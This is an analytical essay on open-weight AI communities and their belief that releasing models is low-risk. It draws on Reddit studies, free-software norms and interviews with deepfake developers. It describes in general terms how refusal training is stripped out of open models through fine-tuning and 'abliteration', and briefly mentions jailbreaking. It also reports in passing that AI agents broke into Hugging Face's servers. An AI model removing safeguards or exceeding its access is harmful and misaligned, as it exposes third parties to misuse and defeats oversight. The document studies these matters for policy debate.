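# Open-source AI communities and the belief that releasing models carries little risk

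## Open-weight models, the people around them, and what a low-risk judgment is

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta, Google and OpenAI have all published such models, most of them language models, which produce text. The communities around these models include hobbyists who run them on their own machines, developers who publish new or altered ones, and websites that host the files. Many people in these communities judge that releasing models carries little risk. Others, including the heads of some AI companies and many safety researchers, think the risk could be large. The disagreement matters for law and company policy because nobody can take back a published model.

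### What weights are

A language model consists mostly of a long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. A program converts text into numbers that stand for words and pieces of words, then multiplies and adds these with the weights, layer after layer, to get a probability for every possible next piece. It picks one, appends it to the text and starts again. The weights start out random. Training repeatedly compares the model's predictions with real text, across an enormous amount of it, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. The program that does the arithmetic is short and free to download, so whoever has the file of weights has, for practical purposes, the model.

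The size of a model's file determines who can run it. Hugging Face (2026), the largest site for sharing models, put the mean size of a downloaded open model in 2025 at 20.8 billion weights. At 16 bits per weight, that is about 42 gigabytes, too much for almost any home graphics card. Rounding each weight to 4 bits shrinks the file to about 10 gigabytes, which fits on a good gaming card, but reduces accuracy somewhat. This rounding, called quantisation, is a large part of why people can run serious models at home. The median download is far smaller, at 406 million weights, and models of that size are mostly used for jobs such as search, tagging and document processing. Automated systems also inflate the count by downloading the same small files repeatedly.

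### What publication changes

A closed lab keeps the weights of its leading models private and sells access to the models. Every request passes through the company's computers, so the company can filter or record it, suspend the account, or change the model overnight. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) describe what a developer loses by publishing the weights.

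People who run an open-weight model themselves can turn off or remove its safeguards. Filters that screen requests and answers are separate programs, so a user at home can leave them off. Refusal training, which makes a model decline harmful requests, is stored in the weights, which the user can alter. One way is fine-tuning, which continues the training on a small set of new examples, in this case examples of compliance. A quicker method, abliteration, involves no new training. The user finds the internal pattern that distinguishes requests the model refuses from requests it answers, and edits the weights so that the pattern no longer forms. The community calls the result an uncensored model. In *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, CBS News counted more than 8,000 entries on Hugging Face under the search term "abliterated". The number of distinct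 models is presumably lower, since several people may upload their own edit of the same model.

Users can trick closed models with cleverly worded prompts, which is called jailbreaking, but the company can see the attempt and fix the weakness. For open weights, Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning will undo any model's safeguards, so protective training can at most make removing them tedious and expensive.

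Publication is also irreversible. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and then restored the earlier version after outside evaluators found that the update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. Even if a host deletes a listing, the copies people have already downloaded keep working. Writing about trade law in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) also concludes that developers lose control of weights once they are released.

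When people run a model on their own hardware, no company sees their requests, and researchers struggle to trace where copies go. A lack of reported harm is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it would be for a closed model, but claims that the hidden harm is large are also hard to support.

Casper and colleagues describe the benefits of open weights alongside the dangers. Because DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model, independent researchers could run safety studies on a system close to the best then available, without asking permission. Users can also run an open-weight model on their own computers, so a patient's notes or a company's code never have to be sent elsewhere, and nobody can withdraw the model from someone who depends on it.

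### Open-weight and open-source

Journalists and hobbyists often call any model they can download "open source." The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, wants the term to have a stricter meaning. In the Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026), Katie Steen-James divides a model into training data, weights and code. Publishers of open-weight models release only the weights. Open-source AI also requires the training code, and either the data or a detailed account of how the developer put it together, so that others can study and rebuild the model as well as run it. Steen-James ties this requirement to the freedoms of the free-software movement, the first of which, often called Freedom 0, is the freedom to run a program for any purpose.

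Researchers can do more when a developer releases more than a model's weights. Ai2 (2026), a non-profit institute, publishes its training data, evaluations and checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training. Using those for its Olmo model, researchers inserted new information into the training data and tracked when the model memorised it and when it lost it again. They could not have done this with the weights alone. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* even expresses some suspicion of open-weight publishers, arguing that when a company withholds data and code, its design decisions become everybody's defaults, and users cannot tell what it withheld or why.

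Users themselves disagree about what "open" means. In *Open AI in the Wild*, Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026) read discussions on r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run models at home, and found purists and pragmatists. Some purists demand everything needed to rebuild a model. Others argue from software licences that open code is enough, because weights resemble a program's icons or artwork, which the user may supply. Pragmatists take whatever they can use, and one member called a language model's source "economically useless" next to its weights. The stricter definition matters less for release risk than this dispute might suggest, because weights are enough to run a model and strip its safeguards.

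### Hobbyists, developers and hosts

The hobbyists run open-weight models locally, on their own hardware instead of through a company's service. Their forum r/LocalLLaMA is named after Meta's Llama models, but members discuss any model that runs at home. Lee and colleagues collected 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments from 61,408 commenters between March 2023 and January 2025, and read 134 posts and 2,270 comments closely. In April 2025 the forum was among the largest 1% on Reddit. Its members wanted privacy (one used models in therapy work and could not send patients' data to a company), stability, no usage fees, and models that would write horror fiction or erotic role-play without refusals. The median participant in the sample wrote a single comment, while a small core wrote far more, so the opinions outsiders attribute to the forum are to a considerable degree those of that core.

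Developers range from large companies to individuals working in their spare time. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) covers about 1,500 mainline open language models, including Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek's models and Llama. Derivative models, made by further training, compressing or merging existing open-weight models, are far more numerous. Alibaba told Fortune (2026) that it had opened more than 460 models and that others had built over 300,000 derivatives from them. In its summer report, quoted by Constellation Research, Hugging Face counted 151,448 Qwen derivatives on its site, growing by 180 to 210 a day. Looser counting may explain part of the gap, since in the spring Hugging Face had counted more than 113,000 derivatives under one method and over 200,000 when it included every model tagged with Qwen's name. The third-largest source of derivatives was Unsloth, a community account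 that publishes compressed and ready-to-train versions of other people's models. Independent developers accounted for 39% of Hugging Face downloads in 2025, up from 17% before 2022, so people with no company behind them made or modified a good part of what ordinary users run.

Hosting platforms store model files and make them easy to find. Jensen Huang, whose chip company Nvidia has agreed to buy Hugging Face, said in September 2026 that the site had more than 18 million users and more than 3 million models (Huang 2026, *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*). In 2025 it had 13 million users and just over 2 million public models. On Civitai, users share image-generation models and small add-on files that give a model a particular style or character. About half of the models on Hugging Face have fewer than 200 downloads, and the 200 most popular account for 49.6% of all downloads. Hugging Face could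 therefore affect about half of its downloads by changing its rules for those 200 models, though people could still share the files elsewhere.

### Five claims inside one judgment

The low-risk judgment is the belief that release risk, the harm that may follow from making a model's weights public, is small, or too small to justify restricting release. People express it as a single attitude, but it contains at least five claims, and evidence for one often has no bearing on another.

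- Misuse of released models does little harm. Lee and colleagues found that members of r/LocalLLaMA supported free fine-tuning and saw little danger in it. This is a claim about quantities, and the relevant quantity is marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already allow.
- Restrictions would not stop bad actors. Forum members argued that bad actors will exist whether or not models are available, and that a ban would push downloads from known sites to anonymous file-sharing, where tampering is harder to spot. Someone can believe this and still think that misuse does terrible harm. It is a claim about what rules can achieve.
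- The benefits outweigh the harm. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, leans this way in *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat*, where the larger worry is what restriction would cost in innovation and liberty. Hugging Face itself supplied a case in the summer of 2026. After OpenAI's agents broke into its servers, it used open-weight models to investigate, because safety filters on closed models had mistaken the forensic work for an attack.
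- Loss of control of AI is remote. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. The claim concerns what the system itself might do, so data on criminals' use of today's models hardly touches it. Publishers of weights do not all dismiss the danger: DeepSeek put loss of control on a list of four key risk areas in an internal policy, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*.
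- Concentrated control of AI is the greater danger. Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, has called concentration of power "the biggest risk in AI", as Lilly (2026), in *It's Official*, reported. The claim ranks one danger above another and so depends on values as well as on forecasts. A person could grant that open models cause serious harm and still prefer that to a world in which two or three companies hold all the capable ones.

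Elizabeth Seger, a researcher whose affiliations include the think tanks Demos and the Tony Blair Institute, accepts the worry about concentrated control of AI but has also signed a paper that rejects the claim that misuse of open models does little harm. She told MIT Technology Review that the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a mass concentration of power, according to a summary in *Media Monitor* (2026). The paper, by Casper and colleagues, has 22 signatories. It attributes a greater potential for misuse to open weights and points out that modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Neither her remark nor the paper commits her to a view on which danger is greater.

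People can oppose a ban on open-weight models without judging the models to be low-risk. Dario Amodei, the head of the closed lab Anthropic, wrote in *Our position on open-weights models* (2026) that his company had never advocated a ban, and he called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He objected that a protectionist ban would not address his greatest fears, chiefly that authoritarian governments will build stronger AI than the United States has. The companies that signed a public letter in support of open weights in July 2026 also acknowledged "real and distinct risks" while urging policymakers not to prohibit them. Counting opponents of bans would therefore overestimate how many people judge the risk to be low.

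### Reinforcement, selection and truth

Reinforcement is any process that keeps or strengthens a belief in a group for reasons other than new evidence about its truth. For example, if members of a forum praise whoever publishes an uncensored model and mock whoever raises a doubt, the belief that such models are harmless may grow stronger even though nobody has learned anything about harm. Praise alone does not prove that this is happening. Lee and colleagues describe members warmly thanking people for sharing useful datasets and tools. Such thanks would reinforce the low-risk judgment only if they also discouraged people from voicing doubts or attracted people who never had them.

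Selection can make a view more common in a group without anyone changing their mind, because people who already hold the view join or stay more often than others. Suppose 1,000 people try a forum, and half of them think release risk is low. If 80% of that half stay, but only 40% of those who think the risk is high, the forum keeps 400 people who think the risk is low and 200 who think it is high. The share of members who hold the low-risk judgment has risen from half to two thirds. Selection also affects organisations that exist to reduce the dangers of AI, since people who think those dangers are slight seldom apply for jobs there.

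Neither process shows that the belief is false, and rejecting a claim because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. An account of a belief's social causes can, however, reduce the weight of the group's agreement. Agreement is evidence for a claim only to the extent that the group would be more likely to agree if the claim were true than if it were false. If selection is so strong that the forum would have agreed with a probability of 0.9 either way, learning of the agreement should neither raise nor lower an observer's estimate. The members' arguments have to be judged separately from how many people agree with them. Whether a restriction would stop a determined criminal, for example, doesn't depend on who raises the point. When the staff of a closed lab or a safety institute agree with one another that the risk is high, selection weakens that evidence in the same way.

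## What members of local-model communities say about release risk

The fullest evidence on what hobbyists think about release risk comes from Lee and colleagues' study of r/LocalLLaMA. They studied how members understand openness, why members adopt or avoid open models, and how members solve problems together. Opinions about danger came up incidentally, mostly when people argued about regulation or complained about models refusing requests. Nobody asked the members whether releasing models is safe, so they weren't trying to impress an interviewer, but they also didn't address several questions an interviewer would have asked.

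### How the researchers chose and read the threads

The collection was too large for a small team to read closely, so Lee and colleagues first sorted the posts by subject with topic modelling. A program turns each post into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups posts whose numbers are close together. This produced 56 topics, of which the researchers selected 23 that were relevant to their questions. They also sampled posts that the program could not place. They took the posts with the most comments and discarded threads that dealt only with closed models, operating-system trouble or particular hardware. Of the 134 remaining posts, 55 concern openness and the reasons for adopting open models, and nearly everything the researchers report about risk comes from those 55. The other 79 concern how members build and repair tools.

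One researcher then labeled passages with codes such as "Regulation" or "Perceived risk low" and grouped the codes into themes. The team met regularly to discuss the codes, but nobody else coded the comments independently, so there is no measure of how often two readers would agree.

The paper gives its sample size as both 134 posts with 2,270 comments and 124 posts with 14,813 comments by 5,647 people. The larger comment count probably covers every comment under the chosen posts, and the smaller one only those the researcher coded, though this wouldn't explain the ten-post difference. The discrepancy hardly affects the paper's account of what members argued, but it makes it harder to convert the number of times a label appears into a share of the membership.

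### How the findings bear on the five claims

**Misuse does little harm.** The published list of labels gives a more mixed picture than the researchers' conclusion that members saw little danger in misuse. It has 14 passages labeled as high perceived risk and 14 as low. The theme's total is only 20, presumably because some comments received both labels. The high-risk example is a complaint about companies that sell AI companions, which the commenter considered isolating and suspected of harvesting data. The low-risk example is about fraud: "Does the absence of an LLM [large language model] prevent people from scamming others?" The labels therefore cover dangers of AI in general, and the even split does not mean that half of those who mentioned risk were afraid of releases.

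The comment about scams is an argument about marginal risk, since it implicitly compares a world with language models to one without them. It doesn't estimate the difference, such as how many more people a scammer could reach with a model's help. Members seldom discussed risk of any kind. The study's 14 themes on openness and adoption total 1,257 coded passages, and the 20 on risk make up less than 2% of them. The label for regulation appears 85 times, about four times as often as the label for risk.

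**Restrictions would not stop bad actors.** This claim has the clearest support in the study, in members' arguments about bad actors and the black market that a ban would create. One member would trust files from Hugging Face or the code-sharing site GitHub, but not "things from a random torrent", which pass between strangers' computers with no host to check them. The strength of the bad-actor argument depends on how much an open model helps a criminal, which members did not try to measure.

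Some members thought companies were publishing weights partly to make legislation harder, since "enforcement becomes pointless" once copies are in circulation. These members saw being unable to recall the weights as protection from regulators, while *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger et al., 2023) counts it against release.

**The benefits outweigh the harm.** Members wrote at length about benefits, with 284 coded passages on tinkering, 144 on cost and 129 on privacy. One member calculated that processing 8 billion tokens (the pieces of words that a model reads and writes) had cost $20 in electricity at home, compared with $400 from the cheapest paid service. Lee and colleagues describe members as choosing between control and flexibility on one side and convenience and performance on the other, a comparison that does not include harm to other people. Members may well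 believe that the benefits outweigh such harm, but the study mostly records them weighing the benefits against slow hardware and difficult installation.

None of the study's labels concerns the belief that loss of control is a remote risk. The closest the study comes is members' objection to SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models. Members said a "kill switch" is incompatible with distributing open models. This objection is about feasibility and leaves open whether a switch would ever be needed.

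Community members' silence about loss of control is poor evidence that they consider it unlikely, because most people don't volunteer it as their main worry, even when they work in the field. In Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, about 3% of 3,718 AI researchers named an existential threat when asked an open question about what worried them most. A larger group mentioned the control or alignment of future systems. Discussion of runaway AI might also have fallen into one of the 33 topics that Lee and colleagues set aside.

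**Concentrated control of AI is the greater danger.** Members disliked the idea of depending on one company. One called the prospect of having no choice but OpenAI "a nightmare". Critics of regulation in the forum saw "safety" as a front for regulatory capture, in which established companies shape the rules to keep competitors out. This suspicion draws on a wider distrust of closed labs. Both complaints express fear of concentrated control, but the study reports no member judging a monopoly worse than loss of control or widespread misuse.

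### Dangers that members take seriously

Members do take some dangers seriously. The sampled threads include a security advisory about GGUF, the file format many people use to download compressed models, and another on the dangers of malicious GGUF files. When a developer shared a tool that collected usage data by default, a commenter replied that collection should be off unless the user turns it on. Members complained about companies that changed a model without notice and broke their work. Most members who discussed erotic role-play defended it, but two passages in the study criticise it as a possible risk to the user, and one of them warns that it could distort how a person sees other people.

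Most of these dangers fall on the person who runs the model, while the misuse that worries safety researchers mainly harms other people, such as scam targets or people shown in fake images. Members can see a corrupted file or a broken workflow for themselves, but they are much less likely to hear about a stranger harmed with a model they helped to distribute. This may explain part of the gap between the two groups, although Lee and colleagues did not test it.

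### "Censorship" and "safeguards"

Members of the forum call refusals "censorship." In 26 of the 34 passages under that heading, members argue that models should not be censored, and in the other 8, that uncensored models represent human beings more accurately. Critics described companies' safety filters as "paternalistic" and compared a filtered model to "a dull knife that can't cut." One member argued that training a model to avoid sexual content makes it reason worse, because people produce such content in ordinary life. Another thought an uncensored model was useful as a statistical picture of how people think, but conceded that the results were "pretty dark." Members who defended erotic role-play called it a safer alternative to conventional pornography.

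Lee and colleagues emphasise that safety researchers list the ease of removing safeguards among the risks of open weights, whereas these members want the models for that very reason and see removing refusals as part of the purpose of a release. The members do not accept that a company should decide what adults may ask a program to write on their own computers.

Safety writers describe the same files very differently. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, refers to variants "with every safety guardrail deliberately removed". In *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), researchers searched Hugging Face with 55 keywords, some in Chinese and Japanese, and used OpenAI's GPT-5 to sort the 17,727 candidates. They counted 12,360 entries connected with removing safety guardrails. Most of these, 8,164, were compressed copies that make existing uncensored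 models easier to run, and 3,471 were original uncensored models. The researchers labelled another 178 entries "malicious datasets".

"Censorship" implies that an authority is suppressing legitimate speech, and "safeguard" implies a danger to guard against, so each word assumes part of what the two sides disagree about. Academics as well as hobbyists use "censorship" for developers' efforts to prevent toxic, illegal or false output. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) includes the objection that developers make debatable choices about what to filter and may hide views that other people consider legitimate.

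The accusation of censorship is true in some cases. *R1dacted* (2025) distinguishes "global" censorship, the refusals that most developers train into their models, from "local" censorship, which is specific to one model. Its main example is DeepSeek's R1, which avoids topics that are politically sensitive in China. The paper finds this behaviour in the downloadable weights as well as in the company's chatbot, so running the model at home does not by itself remove it.

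Calling every refusal censorship groups together refusals to write a horror story, discuss a political event and explain how to culture a pathogen. Someone who has met the first two has good reason to want them removed, but that is not a reason to remove the third. Abliteration does not separate them well, because it targets the internal pattern that refusals share. People who call every refusal a safeguard make the opposite mistake, and make a filter on erotic fiction seem more serious than it is by grouping it with a barrier against biological weapons.

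### How far the forum can speak for others

r/LocalLLaMA is one forum, and Reddit's users are younger and more often male than the population. Lee and colleagues could not correct for this, since 99% of those who posted or commented there displayed no label saying who they were. The sample also favours people who speak up. A member who quietly worries about misuse, or who has never thought about it, leaves no comment to code. The researchers excluded deleted and removed items out of respect for users' privacy, which was reasonable, but it means that nobody can check whether unpopular opinions disappeared more often than popular ones.

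The collection ends on January 30, 2025, ten days after DeepSeek published R1. Open-weight models have since become much more capable. In August 2025 OpenAI tested its open-weight gpt-oss-120b on practical know-how and troubleshooting in biology, knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), it scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and the leading models, open and closed, came within five points of the company's estimate for human experts. A member who wrote in 2023 that releases did little harm was judging much weaker models, and may have been right about those but wrong about later ones. The analysis also pools nearly two years of comments, so it can't show whether members' views changed over that period.

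The study also has no comparison group, so it can't show that members see less risk than other people. That would require asking both groups the same questions, and the available surveys come from different years and use different questions.

Stack Overflow's *Open-source AI* (2025) reports a survey of more than 1,000 users of a question-and-answer site for programmers, 82% of whom had some or a great deal of experience with open-source technology. In this group, 44% called open-source AI a security risk and 48% did not, so familiarity with open source does not seem to be enough to make people dismiss the risk. 86% agreed that open-source AI serves the public's best interest. If the same people answered both questions, at least 30% of them must hold both opinions. Supporting openness while accepting that it carries a risk is closer to the claim that openness has benefits than to the claim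 that misuse does little harm.

Programmers answering Stack Overflow's question may have taken "security risk" to mean a vulnerability in software they install, and Stack Overflow discusses the result alongside the maintenance of open-source projects. McKinsey's *Open source technology in the age of AI*, which surveyed more than 700 technology leaders and senior developers in 41 countries, also reflects adopters' worries. It mentions security concerns together with the time it takes to get value from open tools. Neither result shows how much harm respondents expect a release to cause to people outside their own organisations.

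The general public looks more cautious, at least in older data. *Poll Shows Voters Oppose Open Sourcing AI Models*, from September 2023, found that 47% of American voters opposed open-sourcing powerful models and 23% supported it. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), which advocates stronger rules for AI, commissioned the poll from YouGov. Wording could account for much of the difference from Stack Overflow's 86%, because the poll asked about "powerful" models and the programmers' survey asked about open-source AI in general.

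### Other studies of what people write online

*In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* (Pessianzadeh, Sultana and colleagues, 2025) covers far more Reddit posts than Lee and colleagues read, but its categories miss release risk. The researchers collected 230,576 posts from 39 forums between November 2022 and June 2025, about 21,000 of them from r/LocalLLaMA. Paid annotators labelled a sample, and language models extended the labels to the rest. The categories of distrust include unreliability, opaqueness and malevolence, which the researchers define as a belief that the AI itself has harmful intent. None of these describes someone who trusts a model but fears what criminals will do with it.

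Their annotation also shows how hard it is to infer attitudes from posts. Five people labelled each post in the sample as expressing trust, distrust, both or neither. Agreement was only moderate even after the researchers discarded posts without a majority label, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.42 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A single coder in Lee's study made the subtler judgement of whether a comment implied high or low risk, so the 14 passages on each side are better treated as rough counts.

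Drexel University's account of the results, *What Do People Really Think About Generative AI?*, reports that 31% of posts expressed trust and 26% expressed distrust. Trust outweighed distrust among software developers, technology professionals, academics and business leaders, while the general public, journalists and AI ethicists expressed distrust more often. People mostly judged AI by whether it worked for them, and ethical concerns were less prominent. The researchers caution that this may reflect how people write on social media, where someone may describe a bug and leave a moral worry unstated. The same caution applies to the scarcity of talk about risk on r/LocalLLaMA.

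Researchers at the University of Rochester analysed 33,912 Reddit comments from roughly the six months after ChatGPT appeared, and found both stronger positive and stronger negative opinions in technical forums than elsewhere. Commenters there were happy about the open-source culture around Llama but worried about ethics and AI's effects on society.

The most recent analysis, *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), tracks how Reddit users react when companies release new models. Of the posts that mention only Meta's models, 96.2% come from r/LocalLLaMA, so Meta's reputation in the data largely reflects that forum's opinion. The paper measures whether posts are positive or negative, not what users think about risk, and a user may be negative about a release simply because the model writes poor code. Forums devoted to Anthropic's Claude were more negative about Anthropic's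 models than other forums were, so r/LocalLLaMA's users are not necessarily enthusiastic about open models just because they gather to discuss them.

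## The norm that software should be free for any use

Decades before members of r/LocalLLaMA complained of "censorship", the free-software movement made much the same objection to ordinary programs. The movement turned that objection into a rule that software should be free for any use, which many open-source developers treat as settled. The rule is about users' rights, not how much harm a program does, but people also use it, along with some related arguments, to answer questions about harm.

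### Freedom 0 and the Open Source Definition

The movement's founder, the programmer Richard Stallman, could not repair a faulty printer because he could not edit its proprietary software. The researcher David Gray Widder tells the story in Stack Overflow's *Can you stop your open-source project from being used for evil?* Stallman responded by starting the GNU Project, and in 1984 work began on an operating system that users could change and share.

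The GNU Project's *What is Free Software?* lists four freedoms that users must have: to run a program for any purpose, to study and change it, to pass on copies, and to pass on changed versions. Until about 1990 the list did not include the freedom to run the program. The project then decided to state it explicitly, and numbered it 0 because it was more basic than the other three. Freedom 0 covers any person or organisation, and users do not have to tell the developer what they are using the program for.

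Some developers have proposed licences that forbid particular uses. Stallman argues against them in *Why programs must not limit the freedom to run them* (2012), mostly on practical grounds. A licence that banned torture would depend on courts for enforcement, and a state that tortures people can usually get such a lawsuit dismissed. Developers also disagree about ethics. If each added their own ban, an operating system built from hundreds of components would carry many different restrictions, and users would switch to proprietary systems. His moral argument is that developers should not have this power over users. He compares software to a pen. The seller should not control what buyers write, even though some will write orders to torture a dissident.

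Stallman therefore accepts that people will use free software for terrible things. He relies on the law to deal with them, since fraud is still illegal when committed with a free program. He also points out that developers may leave out features that lend themselves to activities they disapprove of. In the GNU Project's *Free Software Is Even More Important Now*, he adds that someone who writes a program and keeps it private wrongs nobody. Freedom 0 limits the terms on which people may distribute a program, but doesn't oblige anyone to distribute it.

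The Open Source Initiative adopted a similar rule for more commercial reasons. The Initiative's *Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006) rejects licences that discriminate against persons or groups, or that restrict use in any "field of endeavor", such as business or genetic research. The notes explain that the Initiative wants commercial users to join the community. It also does not accept export restrictions as licence terms, although a licence may remind users to obey the law. Widder quotes the Initiative's acknowledgment of the drawback: "Giving everyone freedom means giving evil people freedom, too."

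Both organisations wrote these rules for programs, which consist of instructions that people can read and edit. Advocates have since extended them to AI models. Steen-James, for example, bases the Initiative's stricter definition of open-source AI on the same freedoms. The GNU Project's text is compatible with this extension because it applies the same arguments to any practical work that embodies useful knowledge, a description that fits a file of weights fairly well.

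Taken literally, the free-software rules allow more caution than talk of censorship suggests. The GNU Project concludes that a program that arbitrarily rejects some inputs does not conflict with Freedom 0, because users remain free to remove the code responsible. By that reasoning, a developer who trains a model to refuse certain requests does not violate Freedom 0 either. A user who strips out the refusals exercises the freedom to change the program, and one who uploads the result exercises the freedom to share changed versions. A developer who withholds a model as too dangerous to publish also breaks no rule. A licence that forbids particular uses would break the rules, and some publishers of open-weight models attach such licences.

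### What a shared ideology does for a team

Open-source teams often consist of volunteers who have never met and have no manager. Stewart and Gosain (2006), in *The Impact of Ideology on Effectiveness in Open Source Software Development Teams*, proposed that shared norms, beliefs and values take the manager's place, a mechanism they call "clan control". They expected a shared ideology to help teams both directly and by improving communication, affective trust (based on goodwill between members) and cognitive trust (based on confidence in each other's ability and reliability). They tested this with a survey and objective data on projects hosted on SourceForge, a site for open-source software. Their four measures of effectiveness covered the contributions a team attracted and the work it completed.

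The results supported the main idea that teams whose members adhere to the ideology are more effective, but different parts of the ideology had different effects. Some helped teams attract and keep contributors but reduced their output.

If a shared ideology helps strangers trust one another, a group has a reason to defend it that is unrelated to harm. A member who proposes restricting how people use the software may seem to be threatening the group itself, and others may keep their doubts private. This would reinforce the norm, though Stewart and Gosain studied how well teams worked, not what they thought about misuse. Cause and effect are also somewhat uncertain, since people on a successful team may come to share its ideals. According to a 2025 review of research on open-source ideology, Stewart and Gosain built their framework partly from the writings of famous advocates and called it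 preliminary. The review also cites evidence that a mismatch between a contributor's ideology and a project's can affect the contributor's commitment, which would make selection likely too.

### Eleven members of a deepfake project

Widder, Nafus and colleagues, in *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source* (2022), interviewed eleven members of an open-source project whose software had an obvious harmful use. It makes deepfakes, videos in which one person's face replaces another's. An anonymous Reddit user had published the original face-swapping algorithm, which the project's first leader copied to GitHub. Later leaders rewrote the code and released it under the GNU General Public License (GPL), which requires anyone who publishes a modified version to do so on the same terms.

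The project's leaders publicly opposed abuse. In a statement on GitHub, they described artistic, educational and political uses and refused to support non-consensual, illegal or otherwise unethical ones. In the project's chat server, where more than 500 users were often online at once, even discussing sexual content led to an immediate ban. The researchers chose the project because its community was unusually willing to engage with ethics. They cite a 2019 study that found 96% of deepfakes online were non-consensual pornography, which made the problem hard for members to overlook.

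Widder interviewed the participants individually, most by video call for about an hour and two by text chat. They were all men, mostly from the United States and Europe, with a median of seven years' programming experience and two years with the project. The project's leaders helped write the recruitment message and posted it, so the volunteers may have been friendlier to the leaders' policies than the average user. The researchers caution that what people tell an interviewer may not match what they do, and that open-source communities differ widely. The interviews are good evidence of how some developers reason, but not of how common that reasoning is.

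The members' objections to abuse seem to have been partly moral and partly defensive. Several stressed consent. One leader had no objection to pornography but supported the ban because he did not want to work out whether the people in each video had consented. Another participant, however, thought it acceptable to make a sexual deepfake of someone without their consent as long as nobody else saw it. The project also needed to repair its reputation. Google had removed it from search results, GitHub had put it behind a login page and Discord had banned some of its members. One leader described the public statements as a response to this treatment.

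### How the members' options narrowed

The members opposed abuse but believed they could do little to prevent it, often pointing first to the licence, the GPL. One leader, who had helped to choose it, said that free software has no restrictions "and we can't do anything about that". Changing the licence later would have been very hard because many past contributors, some of them anonymous, would have had to consent. A moderator thought that giving up open source would "kill the project" because fewer people would offer free help and ideas.

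However, the members also treated the GPL as a reason to reject an image filter to block pornography and a watermark to mark videos as fake, although the licence allows developers to include both. Many participants saw "no point" in them, because anyone could remove them from the code. Others thought that forcing restrictions on users would invade their computers, a moral objection that would apply even to a filter that worked.

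The leaders also avoided restricting the software because anyone could copy, or "fork," it. One feared that if he built in filters, users would move to an unfiltered copy run by people with no ethical guidelines and no moderators. Another participant recalled that after GitHub removed a project popular with music pirates, its code spread more widely. These concerns are not unreasonable, but the project never tested them by adding a filter. One member expected a filter to stop many people who wanted to make abusive pornography, because they cared only about the result and did not know how to program.

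Many participants also thought that users, not developers, were responsible for misuse. One compared the project to paint and canvas, whose makers nobody blames for an offensive picture. Several compared it to the image editor Photoshop. One of them conceded that deepfake software had more potential to harm people but left its use to "the individual conscience of the user".

The belief that the technology was inevitable also made stopping seem futile. A leader discussing the project's probable use in an attempt to influence an election said the people involved would otherwise have used another app. Others said that halting their work would only delay the technology and that bans would drive it underground, and one compared it to a genie already out of its bottle.

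The leaders could still refuse to help users. They banned people who asked how to make pornographic deepfakes, and described this as a decision about their own unpaid work that did not conflict with anyone's freedom to run the program. But one leader, who sometimes learned of pornographic uses from crash reports, tried not to read those details because he needed the reports to fix bugs.

### Harms from building and harms from use

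Widder and colleagues explain the members' difficulty by distinguishing implementation harms from use-based harms. Implementation harms arise from faults in code, algorithms or data, and developers can fix them without changing what the software is for. Use-based harms happen when the software works as its makers intended and somebody uses it to hurt another person.

Open code helps address harms that come from how software is built. One participant described a closed-source face-swapping app whose developer had hidden a cryptocurrency miner in it. If the code had been public, others could have found the miner, seen who added it and published a clean version. Fixing bugs does not help a woman whose face appears in a pornographic deepfake, and better software makes the fake more convincing. Publishing the code shows who wrote each line but not who uses the program or for what, and it saves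 an abuser the work of building the tool.

The researchers treat the two kinds of harm as ends of a continuum because a tool's design affects how people use it. A tool that takes days of manual work to set up attracts fewer casual abusers than one with a single button.

Publishing weights does less to expose implementation faults than publishing source code, because nobody can find a fault by reading billions of numbers as they could by reading a program. When Widder discussed the study on a podcast for the Open Source Initiative, his interviewer remarked that developers of AI systems gave him "fuzzier" answers about whether outsiders could inspect their work. Researchers can still test downloaded weights, as they did with DeepSeek's R1. Use-based harms raise the same problem for weights as for code.

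### Four arguments and what each one shows

Coraline Ada Ehmke, a software developer, wrote a licence that requires a program's users to respect human rights. In the abstract of her talk *Four Reasons Not to Care About Ethics in Open Source*, she names four arguments that the deepfake developers used to deny responsibility: Freedom 0, openness, the neutrality of tools, and inevitability. The grouping into four is hers, not Widder and colleagues'. She explains her objections on the podcast Dead Code.

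The arguments could support the conclusion that the risk is small, that the developer is not responsible for the harm, or that nobody can control what users do. These conclusions are independent of each other. For example, a developer may be blameless for a great deal of harm, or responsible for harm that nobody can now prevent.

Ehmke calls Freedom 0 an invitation to ignore consequences. She argues that it gives rights to people who run and modify software but none to people it is used on without their consent. This is a fair criticism of members who thought the licence settled their obligations, but less fair to Stallman, who expects the law to protect victims and leaves developers free to decide what to build. His moral argument, if it succeeds, shows that developers should not police users through licences, but not that they bear no responsibility for publishing a dangerous program. He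 also doesn't claim that misuse is rare.

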